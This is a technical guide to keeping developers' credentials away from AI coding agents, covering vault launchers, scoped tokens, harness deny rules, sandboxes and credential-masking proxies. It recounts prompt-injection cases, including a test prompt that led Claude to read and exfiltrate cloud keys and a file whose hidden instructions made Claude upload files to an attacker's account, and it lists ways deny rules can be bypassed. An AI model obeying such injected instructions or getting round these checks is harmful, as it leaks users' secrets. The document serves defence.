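The configuration is even more sensitive when a team uses one 1Password environment file for both development and production. The file has a variable in place of the vault's name, and the team sets it to "dev" or "prod" when launching the program. If the agent writes the launch command, it also chooses the vault. If it chose "prod" by mistake, the tests would get the production database password, provided the login could open both vaults.

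Developers can make it harder for an agent to change launch configurations by keeping them outside the project folder, where the harness may require approval for edits. If a team keeps secret references in source control, it should review changes to them as carefully as changes to code, because the references contain no secrets but do determine which ones a program receives.

### A separate vault for agents

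A more dependable fix is to give the launcher a login that can't open the other vaults. An older version of 1Password's *run* documentation recommends moving the items needed for `op run` into a separate vault and using a service account with access to that vault only. The current version also gives the option of limiting a service account to particular 1Password Environments (groups of secrets for one workflow). If the agent then changes a reference to point to the production vault, the lookup fails.

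codeshrew suggests much the same arrangement, with a vault called "AI-Agent" and a service account that can only read it. "Read-only" here means that the service account can't change or delete the items. It can still read every secret in the vault, and a database password from that vault may allow its holder to delete the database.

The service account's own token has to be stored somewhere too. If the developer exports it in .zshrc, the agent inherits it and can read the whole agent vault without approval. A service account gives access to much less than desktop approval, which opens the entire account once a person agrees, but nobody has to approve each use. For coding agents the service account seems the better choice, as long as the vault contains only secrets the agent is allowed to have. Also using the desktop app in the agent's terminal would undo much of the benefit.

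1Password has also introduced a Credential Broker, which gives short-lived access to secrets without a service account token. It is for automated build systems and other machine workflows, so it doesn't obviously solve the problem on a laptop.

Moving a secret into a vault leaves existing copies on the machine, so a developer should put a newly issued secret in the vault and revoke the old one. Copies left in shell history or an old .env file then stop working.

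### Smaller and shorter-lived credentials

Developers can also limit the credential itself, which helps regardless of how the agent or an attacker gets it. For GitHub, codeshrew recommends a token that covers only the repositories the agent works on and expires within 60 days. The token would let the agent read and write code and pull requests (proposed code changes) and read issues, but nothing else. An agent that only reviews code doesn't need permission to write to the repository.

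Some services can issue credentials that last hours or minutes. Amazon's temporary cloud credentials expire automatically, and the tokens that GitHub issues to an app installed on a repository last one hour. An agent could use a token of this kind with permission only to read one repository. The difference from a broad, permanent token is considerable:

| If someone steals the token | Broad token with no expiry date | One-hour token that can only read one repository |
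|---|---|---|
| What they can read | Every private repository the developer can open | One repository |
| What they can change | Code in all of those repositories, and possibly their settings | Nothing |
| How long it works | Until someone cancels it | At most an hour |
| If it turns up in an old log months later | It may still work | It is worthless |

If the token leaks at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the developer notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, a thief with the broad token has had 63 hours in which to add malicious code to any of the developer's projects. The narrow token would have worked for an hour at most and only allowed the thief to copy one project.

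That may still be serious. A program can copy a repository in minutes, so the one-hour limit does little to keep the code confidential. If the code contains other passwords, the thief gets those as well.

Expiry also protects less against an agent that is still running on the developer's machine. Developers often let a tool renew its credentials automatically from a saved login so that long tasks aren't interrupted. If a hijacked agent can use that login, it can keep getting new one-hour tokens until someone stops it. Those tokens are still limited to reading one repository, provided the saved login can't issue broader ones. So restricting what a token can do is probably more important for agents than restricting how long it lasts, though it is best to do both.

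For production systems, the simplest protection is to keep the credentials off the developer's machine. A separate build system can hold them and deploy only code that a person has approved. The agent then can't read the production password or use a login left behind by an earlier deployment. It also can't investigate a production fault directly, so the developer may have to give it selected logs or a copy of the database without customers' data. This slows some debugging, but it seems a reasonable trade-off for most projects.

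## Deny rules: what the agent's own program will refuse

Even with a clean environment and a vault launcher, the .env file remains in the project and the cloud keys remain in the home directory. A developer who has to keep these files can configure the harness to refuse the agent's attempts to read them.

### Instructions and rules

Many developers start by writing "never read .env" in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code adds to the model's context. The model may not follow this instruction. If it calls the file-reading tool on .env anyway, the instruction doesn't stop Claude Code from carrying out the call.

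The harness checks each tool call from the model against its deny rules before running it. Anthropic writes that permission rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". A prompt injection in a README file might make the model ignore CLAUDE.md, but the deny rules would still apply to the resulting tool call.

The names of some features and files can mislead. Cursor's "Rules" are standing instructions, which its *LLM Safety and Controls* describes as "suggestions, not guarantees". Some Claude Code projects contain a .claudeignore file, but it has no effect, and Anthropic advises moving its entries into deny rules.

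Instructions are still useful alongside deny rules. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's agent often retried a blocked command unchanged until the harness began to show which limit had stopped it. A line in CLAUDE.md on how to run the tests without opening .env could similarly keep the agent from trying other ways to read the file.

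### Deny, then ask, then allow

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule refuses a tool call, an ask rule prompts the developer, and an allow rule lets the call run without a prompt. Each rule names a tool and usually adds a pattern in parentheses, as in `Read(./.env)` or `Bash(git push *)`, where Bash is the shell tool. A deny rule with only the tool's name removes the tool from the model's context.

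For each call, the harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. A more specific rule gets no priority. Suppose a developer wants to stop the agent from looking up secrets in 1Password but let it run the tests through the `op run` launcher:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(op *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(op run --env-file=test.env -- npm test)"]
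  }
}
```

The test command matches both rules. The harness checks the deny rule first and refuses the command, so the allow rule has no effect. The developer would have to narrow the deny rule to the `op` subcommands that print secrets, such as `Bash(op read *)`.

The allow rule should stay as exact as it is here, because `Bash(op run *)` would approve any program the agent put after `op run`, with the secrets in its environment. Anthropic gives a similar warning about `npx` and `docker exec`, which also run whatever command follows them.

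The strict order can be inconvenient, but it makes sense when rules come from several files, some of them written by other people. A repository can include its own allow rules, which Claude Code applies only after the developer trusts the folder. Even then, they can't cancel a deny rule in the developer's own settings. The repository's deny rules apply even without that trust, because they can only restrict the agent.

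Developers can make an exception in the deny list with a pattern that starts with an exclamation mark. If the list has `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)`, the agent can open sample.env, but the harness still refuses any other file ending in .env. The exception only affects earlier rules from the same settings source, and it can't unblock a file inside a folder that a rule blocks as a whole.

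### Where a path rule points

Each path pattern has an anchor, the directory where matching starts, and the rule blocks only files below it. The first characters of the pattern determine the anchor:

| Pattern starts with | Anchor |
|---|---|
| `//` | The top of the filesystem |
| `~/` | The user's home directory |
| `/` | A directory that depends on which settings file contains the rule |
| `./` or a plain name | The agent's current directory |

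Suppose a developer, Alice, puts three deny rules in her user settings, which apply to all her projects:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(./.env)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Read(/secrets/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

She then starts Claude Code in /Users/alice/code/shop.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it doesn't block |
|---|---|---|
| `Read(./.env)` | /Users/alice/code/shop/.env | .env files in parent folders or other projects |
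| `Read(~/.aws/**)` | Everything in /Users/alice/.aws | Copies of the cloud keys elsewhere |
| `Read(/secrets/**)` | Everything in /Users/alice/.claude/secrets | /Users/alice/code/shop/secrets |

The third rule guards a folder that probably doesn't exist, because a single leading slash in user settings refers to ~/.claude, the folder that holds those settings. Alice probably meant the secrets folder in her project. A reader used to Unix paths might instead read the rule as referring to a folder at the top of the filesystem, but that would need two slashes.

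Older documentation may have added to the confusion. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still described a path with a single leading slash as relative to the project root, with no exception for user settings. Claude Code warns at startup about a deny rule that names an unknown tool, but Anthropic mentions no such warning for a path that doesn't exist, so Alice might not notice the mistake until the agent had read a secret.

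Alice could protect the shop's secrets folder by moving the same rule to the project's own settings file. For a rule in user settings that should apply inside every project, Anthropic recommends starting the pattern with `//` or `~/`. Since Alice keeps her projects in `~/code`, `Read(~/code/**/secrets/**)` should work. She can check each rule by putting a harmless file in the folder and asking the agent to read it.

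The way a path is written also determines which folders a rule covers. Anthropic describes `Read(./.env)` only as matching the file in the current directory, whereas `Read(.env)` matches a file of that name in any folder below it, such as `services/api/.env`. `Read(//**/.env)` covers the whole machine. For folders, the depth can also depend on whether the rule denies or allows access. In a deny rule, `secrets/**` matches a `secrets` folder at any depth below the current directory, but in an allow rule it matches only the top-level one.

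### Links and copies

A symlink is a file or folder name that points to another location. If the agent requests a file through a symlink, Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do. So if the developer denies `Read(~/.ssh/**)`, Claude Code blocks the agent from reading an SSH key in that folder through a link inside the project, even if the developer has allowed reads throughout the project.

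Some developers keep their configuration files in one repository and link to them from the home directory. If ~/.aws is a link to ~/dotfiles/aws, then on macOS and Linux `Read(~/.aws/**)` also blocks reads from ~/dotfiles/aws. Before version 2.1.268, the agent could still read the files there by using their real path.

Copies are harder to block because the rules match files' paths, not their contents. A backup called env-old.txt matches none of Alice's rules. Such copies seem to be common, judging by GitGuardian's data from compromised machines.

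Developers can avoid listing every sensitive folder by using the setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. It makes Claude's file tools refuse any path that isn't in the project or in a folder the developer has added, even in the mode that skips permission prompts. That would protect most of the home directory, though the project's own .env file would still need a deny rule.

### Which reads a rule stops

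Anthropic's late-2026 documentation describes the following coverage for a rule such as `Read(.env)`:

| How the file might be read | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| The built-in Read tool | Yes |
| The built-in search tools, Grep and Glob | Yes, on a "best-effort" basis |
| The developer mentions the file with @, or has it open in a connected editor | Yes, also on a best-effort basis |
| A shell command that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`, `head`, `tail` or `sed`, names the file | Yes |
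| A shell redirection feeds the file to a command | Yes, since version 2.1.257 |
| A shell command searches the whole folder without naming the file | No |
| A script or other program opens the file itself | No |

Deny rules block some shell commands and miss others because the harness has only a command's text to check before running it. If the text names .env, the harness can compare that name with its rules, but it can't detect files that a program will open without the command naming them.

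For example, `npm test` doesn't mention .env, but the project's test code may load the database password from that file. The deny rule doesn't block this, so the tests keep working. However, the password can still reach the model through the tests' output, and a malicious package can still read the file. The rule is most useful against an over-helpful agent, because it blocks the agent's usual ways of reading .env.

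A Read rule also stops the built-in Edit and Write tools from changing or creating the file. The notebook-editing tool is an exception and needs an Edit rule.

### Guides that are out of date

Read rules apply to some shell commands, but many guides claim that they apply to none. UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, say that `Read(~/.ssh/**)` "cannot stop" a `cat` command that prints an SSH key. Freitag writes that denying reads of .env blocks only the Read tool and a few other built-in tools. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, updated on 31 August 2026, describes file tools and shell commands as two paths under separate controls, and doesn't mention that Read rules apply to some shell commands.

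Anthropic no longer documents the rules this way. Its May 2026 documentation already applied them to `cat`, `head`, `tail` and `sed`, and the later version adds `tee` and redirections.

The claim may well have been true when some of these guides appeared. Freitag quotes an older version of Anthropic's documentation that mentions only built-in tools. In *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, jankovd describes a session in which several Read rules failed to stop a shell command from reading a secrets folder. It is unclear exactly when Anthropic extended the coverage.

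The coverage has also kept changing. According to Aident AI's *Claude Code Keeps Prompting for Read(.env)*, version 2.1.259 checked more shell commands against Read rules, and users then complained of unnecessary prompts. One user got a prompt for a search limited to TypeScript files, which couldn't include .env. Aident AI treats a prompt before an unrestricted search of the project as correct behaviour, but Anthropic's newer documentation lists that kind of search as outside the rule, so developers can't count on the rule to catch it.

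The older guides' main advice is still sound, because a Read rule alone doesn't keep a file from every program the agent runs. If the developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the harness adds the paths from these rules to the sandbox's limits, and the operating system enforces those limits on shell commands and their subprocesses.

### Rules about commands

Bash rules match the text of a command. The harness processes the command first so that small variations don't defeat a rule. It splits a compound command and applies a deny rule if any part matches, even one nested inside another command. It also ignores certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, which runs another program under a time limit. In spring 2026, Anthropic extended deny rules to commands run through `sudo` and several similar wrappers.

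A deny rule still can't guarantee that a program won't run. Another program or a script can start it, and the text of the command may then not match the pattern. Anthropic says that a deny rule covers the form of the command Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

The deny rule `Bash(op read *)` would stop most casual attempts to print a secret from 1Password. A hijacked agent, or one that keeps trying to fix a login error, might still reach the vault in a way the rule doesn't match. Such a bypass matters much less if the vault login can open only a few unimportant items.

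Rules that try to control a command's arguments have the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of an allow rule meant to restrict the download tool `curl` to GitHub addresses. The rule misses ordinary variations, such as an option placed before the address. When an allow rule misses a variation, the only result is usually an extra prompt, but when a deny rule misses one, the command may run, depending on the other rules and the permission mode.

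Allow rules carry a different risk for credentials. If the developer approves a shell command and selects "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the command's text in a settings file, and that text can include a secret typed into the command.

### Hooks

A hook lets developers replace a fixed pattern with their own program. Claude Code runs a PreToolUse hook after the model produces a tool call and before any permission prompt. The hook receives the call's details and can block the call, force a prompt, or let the call continue without one. In the 1Password example, a hook could permit the exact test command and reject every other use of `op`. The developer would first have to remove the broad deny rule, because a hook's approval doesn't override that rule.

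Hooks can also check a file's contents. Cursor runs hooks before the agent reads a file, and its documentation includes a script that blocks any file containing text in the format of a GitHub token. Such a hook could catch the token in env-old.txt, which a path rule would miss. It wouldn't catch an ordinary database password, which has no recognisable format.

A hook that checks shell commands has the same limitation as a Bash rule. It checks only the command the agent asks to run, but a harmless-looking command can start a script that reads anything.

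### Who can override a deny rule

An organisation can put deny rules in managed settings, which administrators install on developers' machines. No user setting, project setting or command-line option can override these rules. Administrators can also make managed settings the only settings that supply permission rules. This presumably discards any stricter rules developers have written for themselves, so the managed list would need to be thorough.

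Users' own settings can't override a managed deny rule, which the University of Vermont calls "absolute", but Anthropic describes an exception for mods, a kind of add-on that can answer permission checks. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the organisation permits it, or if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login.

Developers working on their own are therefore less protected. A mod they install for convenience could approve, without prompting them, a read of ~/.aws that their deny rule forbids. Before they install a mod that handles permission checks, they need to trust it about as much as they trust the harness.

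### How Codex and Cursor compare

Codex and Cursor rely more on the operating system to block access to files than Claude Code's rules do without its sandbox. The table lists what enforces the block in each case.

| Access attempt | Claude Code: Read deny rule | Codex: "deny" entry | Cursor: .cursorignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | Harness | Harness | Harness |
| Shell commands | Harness, if it recognises the command and the command names the file | Operating system | Operating system, if the command runs in the sandbox and the project uses Git |
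| MCP servers | Not covered by a path rule | Not covered | Not covered |

### Codex's deny entries

In Codex, the developer writes a permission profile that marks each path as "read", "write" or "deny". A profile close to what Alice wanted would be:

```toml
default_permissions = "project-edit"

[permissions.project-edit]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-edit.filesystem]
glob_scan_max_depth = 3
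"~/.aws" = "deny"

[permissions.project-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
"secrets" = "deny"
```

The last two entries apply inside the project. A "deny" entry blocks reading and writing. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex enforces it on shell commands through macOS's Seatbelt sandbox, or through bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. A script that opens .env itself therefore fails, whereas a Claude Code rule without the sandbox would not stop it. Tests that load their password from .env would also fail, so the developer would have to supply the password through a launcher. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* indicates that since April 2026 the harness has also checked these entries for its own file tools.

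The order of precedence is almost the reverse of Claude Code's. A more specific path overrides a broader one, and "deny" takes precedence only between equally specific entries. Adding `"~/.aws/config" = "read"` to the profile should make Amazon's general settings readable while the keys stay blocked. This order is more flexible, but it makes a deny entry easier to undo by accident, because another configuration file can add a more specific entry to the same profile.

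On Linux and Windows, Codex has to find the files that match a pattern such as `**/*.env` before the sandbox starts. The depth setting limits how many folder levels it searches, so a .env file in a deeply nested folder may remain readable. A higher limit makes startup slower.

A more serious problem is that permission profiles don't work with Codex's older sandbox settings. If `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex generally uses the older settings and ignores the profile, including its deny entries. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* offers a "hardened" configuration that contains both, so its deny entries would have no effect under OpenAI's current description. The configuration also uses an older value, "none", in place of "deny".

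Administrators can impose their own list of unreadable paths through a managed file. Vaughan explains that Codex then restricts users to sandbox modes that can enforce the list, so a developer can't bypass it by turning the sandbox off. Commands that the developer has approved to run outside the sandbox have their own controls.

### Cursor's ignore file

Cursor's .cursorignore file lists paths in the same style as .gitignore. Cursor warns that the file "is not a security boundary". Its employees have described the file in more detail, and somewhat more favourably, on the company's forum.

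In the 2026 thread *Documentation feedback*, an employee explained that Cursor's built-in file tools always check the ignore file, .cursorignore. The operating system also enforces it on shell commands, but only those that run inside Cursor's sandbox. On macOS the system refuses the read, and on Linux the sandbox covers the ignored file with an unreadable one. An employee confirmed in another thread, *Clarification request*, that this was intentional and applied to any program inside the sandbox. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists .cursorignore as always write-protected, so the agent can't remove entries from it.

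A user found that sandboxed commands could read ignored files when the project wasn't a Git repository. An employee replied in *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository* that Cursor doesn't enforce the ignore rules in such projects, to avoid searching enormous folders. Running `git init` in the project folder turns enforcement on.

The user objected that Cursor should refuse to start the sandbox in such a case, since the developer would otherwise believe the files were protected. That seems right, because for credentials a visible failure is much better than protection that is missing without warning. Codex refuses to run a command if the sandbox can't enforce the selected policy.

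Cursor has been slow to document these details publicly. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a change log, records that on 29 August Cursor added a warning that terminal commands and MCP tools can still read ignored files. The log doesn't include the exception for sandboxed commands that the employee had proposed adding.

The sources also disagree about which files Cursor ignores by default. Cursor's *Ignore files* states that Cursor ignores .env files by default and respects .gitignore. But in *Dot env files are being read by the agent*, a Cursor employee wrote that version 2.5 deliberately removed the defaults that covered .env. In *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*, another employee said that .gitignore affected only the search index and didn't stop the agent from reading a file. Developers should list .env in .cursorignore or in the global ignore list, which applies to all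 their projects. According to an employee in *Enterprise question*, the global list is a personal setting that companies can't enforce, so a company that wants an enforceable rule would need hooks.

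## Operating-system sandboxes and credential proxies

A script that opens .env itself bypasses a deny rule. But the operating system handles every file the script opens and every connection it makes, so limits set at that level still apply while the script runs.

### How bubblewrap and Seatbelt confine a command

Claude Code's sandbox sets such limits on the agent's shell commands. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program in its own namespaces, which are private views of parts of the system. Inside the sandbox, some folders are missing or read-only, processes outside the sandbox are hidden, and the network has no connection to the real one. On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is built in. A program under Seatbelt has the ordinary view of the machine, but the system checks its actions against a profile and blocks whatever the profile forbids. Native Windows has no equivalent,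 so Anthropic tells Windows users to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment.

Subprocesses inherit these limits, much as they inherit environment variables. If the agent runs `npm test` in the sandbox, the test runner and every package it loads have the same restrictions.

On Linux, the private process list also protects tokens that vault launchers leave exposed. If a developer starts an MCP server through `op run`, a sandboxed command can't read a token from the server's environment, because the command's /proc folder doesn't include that server. This protection may be unavailable when the sandbox runs inside a Docker container, since bubblewrap often can't create a private /proc there.

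A sandboxed command reaches the internet only through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each connection's host name against the developer's list of allowed domains. That list starts empty, and in the ordinary permission mode Claude Code asks the developer about each new domain.

Tools such as curl, npm and Git over HTTPS read the proxy's address from environment variables and connect through it. Plain SSH and most database drivers ignore those variables, so they can't connect even to an allowed host.

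### Why files and connections both need limits

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step asked Claude to read ~/.aws/credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's training and the classifiers had little basis for detecting the attack, because the instruction came from the user, as a legitimate one would.

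A file limit would have stopped Claude from reading the keys, and a network limit would have stopped the upload. Either would have been enough against this prompt, but each is weak without the other. With only a file limit, a command can send any server whatever it can still read, including secrets the developer forgot to block. With only a network limit, a command can alter a shell startup file or an installed program, which later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

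For the same reason, Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing its own settings, hooks and MCP configuration, even inside the project folder. Otherwise a command could add an MCP server that Claude Code would then start outside the sandbox.

### What the defaults leave open

Developers have to turn the sandbox on, and its default limits protect files from changes much better than they protect secrets from being read. The defaults below come from Anthropic's settings reference of late November 2026.

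| Situation | Default |
|---|---|
| A new installation | The sandbox is off |
| A sandboxed command reads a file | Allowed almost everywhere, including credential files |
| A sandboxed command writes a file | Allowed only in the project, a temporary folder and folders the developer has added |
| The sandbox can't start | Claude Code runs commands without it |
| A command fails inside the sandbox | Claude may try again outside it, usually after approval |
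| A sandboxed command needs permission | The usual permission rules apply; before version 2.1.324, Claude Code approved most such commands automatically |

With these defaults and the sandbox on, the command in the February exercise could still have read the Amazon keys. If it had printed them, they would have entered the model's context. Only the network limit would have kept them from the outside server, and a user who has just pasted in a prompt might well approve the domain it needs. Developers can set `strictAllowlist` to make the sandbox refuse unlisted domains without asking for approval.

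Claude Code's sandbox leaves SSH keys readable by default and covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools follow the permission rules instead, and hooks and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access. *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's introduction to the sandbox, therefore overstates the protection when it says that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys".

Blocking a file in the sandbox settings doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from opening it. A Read deny rule is the better choice for most files because it covers both the file tools and the sandbox. The setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` also removes sandboxed commands' access to most of the home directory. Neither the rule nor the setting restricts MCP servers. To confine MCP servers and hooks as well, the developer has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine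 or the standalone version of Anthropic's sandbox.

### Blocking and masking credentials

The setting `sandbox.credentials` lists the files and environment variables to keep from sandboxed commands. An entry with the mode "deny" makes a file unreadable or removes a variable. With "mask", the command gets a placeholder, and the proxy puts the real secret into approved requests. A developer who wants the agent to use GitHub but not Amazon's cloud or the npm package registry might write this in ~/.claude/settings.json:

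```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["api.github.com"],
      "tlsTerminate": {}
    },
    "credentials": {
      "files": [
        { "path": "~/.aws/credentials", "mode": "deny" }
      ],
      "envVars": [
        { "name": "NPM_TOKEN", "mode": "deny" },
        {
          "name": "GH_TOKEN",
          "mode": "mask",
          "injectHosts": ["api.github.com"]
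        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Claude Code protects only the credentials the developer lists here. If the shell also exports PGPASSWORD, sandboxed commands still receive it. The NPM_TOKEN entry doesn't affect hooks or MCP servers. To remove credentials from their environments, the developer needs a separate Claude Code filter, CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB.

A project's settings can add "deny" entries, but Claude Code ignores any "mask" entries there. A mask allows the proxy to send a real credential to a destination, and whoever wrote the repository shouldn't choose that destination.

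### One GitHub request

Suppose the developer uses Linux and asks the agent to list the project's open issues.

1. Claude Code creates a placeholder for GH_TOKEN that lasts for the session.
2. The model calls the shell tool with a command for `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. The harness starts it in the sandbox with the placeholder in GH_TOKEN.
3. `gh` treats the placeholder as an ordinary token. It puts it in the request's authorization header, the line that tells GitHub who is asking, and sends the request to the proxy.
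4. The proxy finds api.github.com in the list of allowed domains and decrypts the request. It then checks `injectHosts`, which also names api.github.com, and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
5. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub. GitHub returns the issues, `gh` prints them, and they enter the model's context.

The command never holds the real token. If it prints its environment while debugging, the model receives only the placeholder. A malicious package that sends the placeholder to its author's server doesn't leak the real token, even if the developer has allowed that server, because `injectHosts` doesn't include it.

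This last protection depends on the developer setting `injectHosts`. If the entry omits it, the proxy inserts the real token into requests to every allowed domain. A developer who later allows another site, perhaps to download documentation, would then also allow that site to receive the GitHub token.

### Why the proxy has to decrypt the request

HTTPS encrypts traffic with a protocol called TLS, normally all the way from `gh` to GitHub. An ordinary proxy passes the encrypted data along and can read little more than the name of the destination. It can refuse a connection to an unknown host, but it can't find or replace a placeholder in the request.

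Masking requires TLS termination at the proxy, meaning that the encrypted connection from `gh` ends there. The proxy presents a certificate for api.github.com that it has signed itself, so `gh` has to trust the certificate authority behind that signature. The proxy then opens a second encrypted connection to GitHub. A man-in-the-middle attack uses the same technique, but here the developer has set it up.

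The `tlsTerminate` line in the example turns this on and creates a certificate authority for the session. Anthropic still labels the feature experimental. Without it, masking fails safely because the placeholder goes to GitHub unchanged and GitHub rejects the login.

Certificates can be a nuisance, because each program has to trust the new certificate authority, and some keep their own lists of trusted authorities. In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic suggests avoiding this problem with a custom tool. The agent calls the tool, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request, so nothing has to decrypt the agent's traffic. But someone has to write and maintain such a tool for each service.

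### Why Amazon requests need a new signature

Replacing a placeholder works for GitHub because the request contains the token. An Amazon client instead uses its secret key to calculate a signature over the request's contents. It sends the signature and an access key ID, which identifies the key, but not the secret key itself. Amazon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and checks that the signatures match.

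If the client has only a placeholder, it calculates a signature that Amazon will reject. The request doesn't contain the secret key, so the proxy can't simply substitute the real one and has to replace the signature with one calculated from the real key. It identifies these requests by the placeholder for the access key ID, so the developer has to mask both AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID and AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY. If only the secret key is masked, the proxy doesn't re-sign the request and Amazon rejects it.

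The proxy can't recalculate every kind of signature, so it rejects streaming uploads and presigned URLs (links that contain their own signature) if they were signed with a masked key. An agent that uploads large files to Amazon's storage may therefore need a temporary, narrowly limited credential instead of a masked one.

### Masked files on Linux and macOS

Many developers log in to `gh` once and leave the token in `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`. On Linux, a sandboxed command that opens a masked file reads a copy containing a placeholder, which the proxy replaces as before. On macOS, the command can't read the file, so "mask" has the same effect as "deny" and `gh` can't use the token stored there.

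This is probably because bubblewrap can put a different file at the same path in the command's private view, while Seatbelt can only allow or deny access to the real file. Masked environment variables work on both systems because Claude Code sets their values when it starts the command. A Mac user can supply the token through GH_TOKEN instead.

Developers can specify a pattern that matches only the token, so that `gh` can still read the rest of its settings. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code skips the entry by default, and sandboxed commands on Linux can read the original file. A change in the file's format could therefore expose the token. Developers can make the file unreadable when the pattern fails to match, or use "deny" for a file that the agent doesn't need.

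### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes runs each agent, including its file tools, in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. The file tools therefore can't reach the home directory on the developer's machine, whereas Claude Code's can. A kernel bug that let a program escape from bubblewrap wouldn't be enough to get it out of the virtual machine.

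The real credentials stay outside the virtual machine, normally in the operating system's keychain. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the developer's machine that adds them to outgoing HTTPS requests. For built-in services such as GitHub, the proxy overwrites whatever the agent put in the authorization header. A program in the virtual machine can make authenticated requests without even a placeholder credential, so a malicious package can also use the GitHub login, although it can't steal the token.

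Docker can also fetch a secret from 1Password using a reference like those in `op run`. The lookup happens outside the virtual machine, so the agent doesn't share the developer's unlocked terminal session.

For services without built-in support, Docker has an experimental feature that replaces placeholders only in headers the developer has chosen. This restriction is sensible because, if a proxy replaced placeholders anywhere in a request, an agent that quoted its placeholder in a GitHub comment could publish the real token. Docker's proxy also searches the responses to these requests for the secret and masks it, in case a service repeats it in an error message. It recognises several common encodings but doesn't check messages sent over a WebSocket (a continuous two-way connection) or detect a secret that the service has split into pieces.

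Several routes remain around the isolation:

- In direct mode, the virtual machine shares the developer's working folder, so the agent can read a .env file in it. Docker's clone mode protects the original files from changes but still mounts the repository for reading. Developers should move secrets out of the project in either case.
- Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent by default when one is running, so programs in the virtual machine can log in wherever its keys work and the network policy allows.
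- MCP servers on the developer's own machine run outside the virtual machine, and the agent can call their tools through a gateway. Docker advises developers to treat these servers as trusted.
- Some third-party add-ons can have the real login token sent into the virtual machine, through an option called `passthrough`.

### A proxy that checks the branch

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a sandbox on remote servers and handles Git through a separate proxy. The Git client in the sandbox has a limited credential for the proxy and none for GitHub. When the agent pushes code, the proxy checks that credential, the repository and the branch. It attaches the real GitHub token only if the push goes to the branch configured for the session.

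| | Claude Code sandbox with masking | Docker Sandboxes | Claude Code on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is isolated | Shell commands | The whole agent | The whole session |
| What the agent's commands hold | A placeholder | A placeholder | A limited credential for the proxy |
| Where the real GitHub token is | On the developer's machine, outside the sandbox | On the developer's machine, outside the virtual machine | In a service outside the sandbox |
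| What the proxy checks before adding it | The destination | The destination | The repository and branch |

The last row probably matters most for misuse. A proxy that checks only the destination will attach the token to any request to api.github.com, whether the request reads an issue or deletes the repository.

### Using a token without being able to read it

Masking therefore protects against exposure and leaks much more than against misuse. If hidden text in an issue causes the agent to close every pull request, the proxy will authenticate the agent's API requests. The simplest remedy is to give the proxy a narrowly scoped token. Docker's example passes on the token from the developer's own `gh` login, which is convenient, but that token may give access to every repository the developer can reach.

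The proxy can also leave certain requests unauthenticated. Cardwell's *Auth Proxy Injection for LLMs* describes a home-made sandbox whose proxy can add a GitHub token only to GET and HEAD requests, which normally just retrieve data. The agent can still send a request that changes something, but it goes out without the token.

That rule doesn't suit GraphQL, a query language that usually uses the same type of request for reading and writing. Cardwell had to make the proxy examine the query and leave out the token if the query would change data. This suggests that such filtering could take a lot of work for a team that uses a dozen services, since each defines a write differently.

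Vyskočil and colleagues place the check later in their open-source environment, Terok. The agent pushes to a local copy of the repository and has no access to the original. The developer then reviews the result and decides what to forward. The agent can make many small commits without interruption, but reviewing them all at the end takes time, and Vyskočil and colleagues admit that deliberately concealed malicious code would be hard to spot.

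None of these methods keeps data confidential once the agent is allowed to read it. An agent with a read-only token can copy private code into its context and then try to send it out through another allowed domain.

### What an allowed domain allows

Anthropic learned this from a vulnerability report about Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, which ran in a virtual machine with a short list of allowed domains. One of them was api.anthropic.com, which the product needed to reach the model. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the list.

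Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything anyone can do there. It changed the proxy to pass only requests with the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer worked.

Few developers can add a check like that for every site. GitHub is a particular problem because most coding agents need it, but anyone with an account can publish text and files there. Docker's proxy adds the GitHub token for a list of domains that includes gist.github.com, a site for sharing snippets. Developers should probably treat github.com as a place where a hijacked agent could publish data, and avoid allowing access to the site in a session that handles confidential files.

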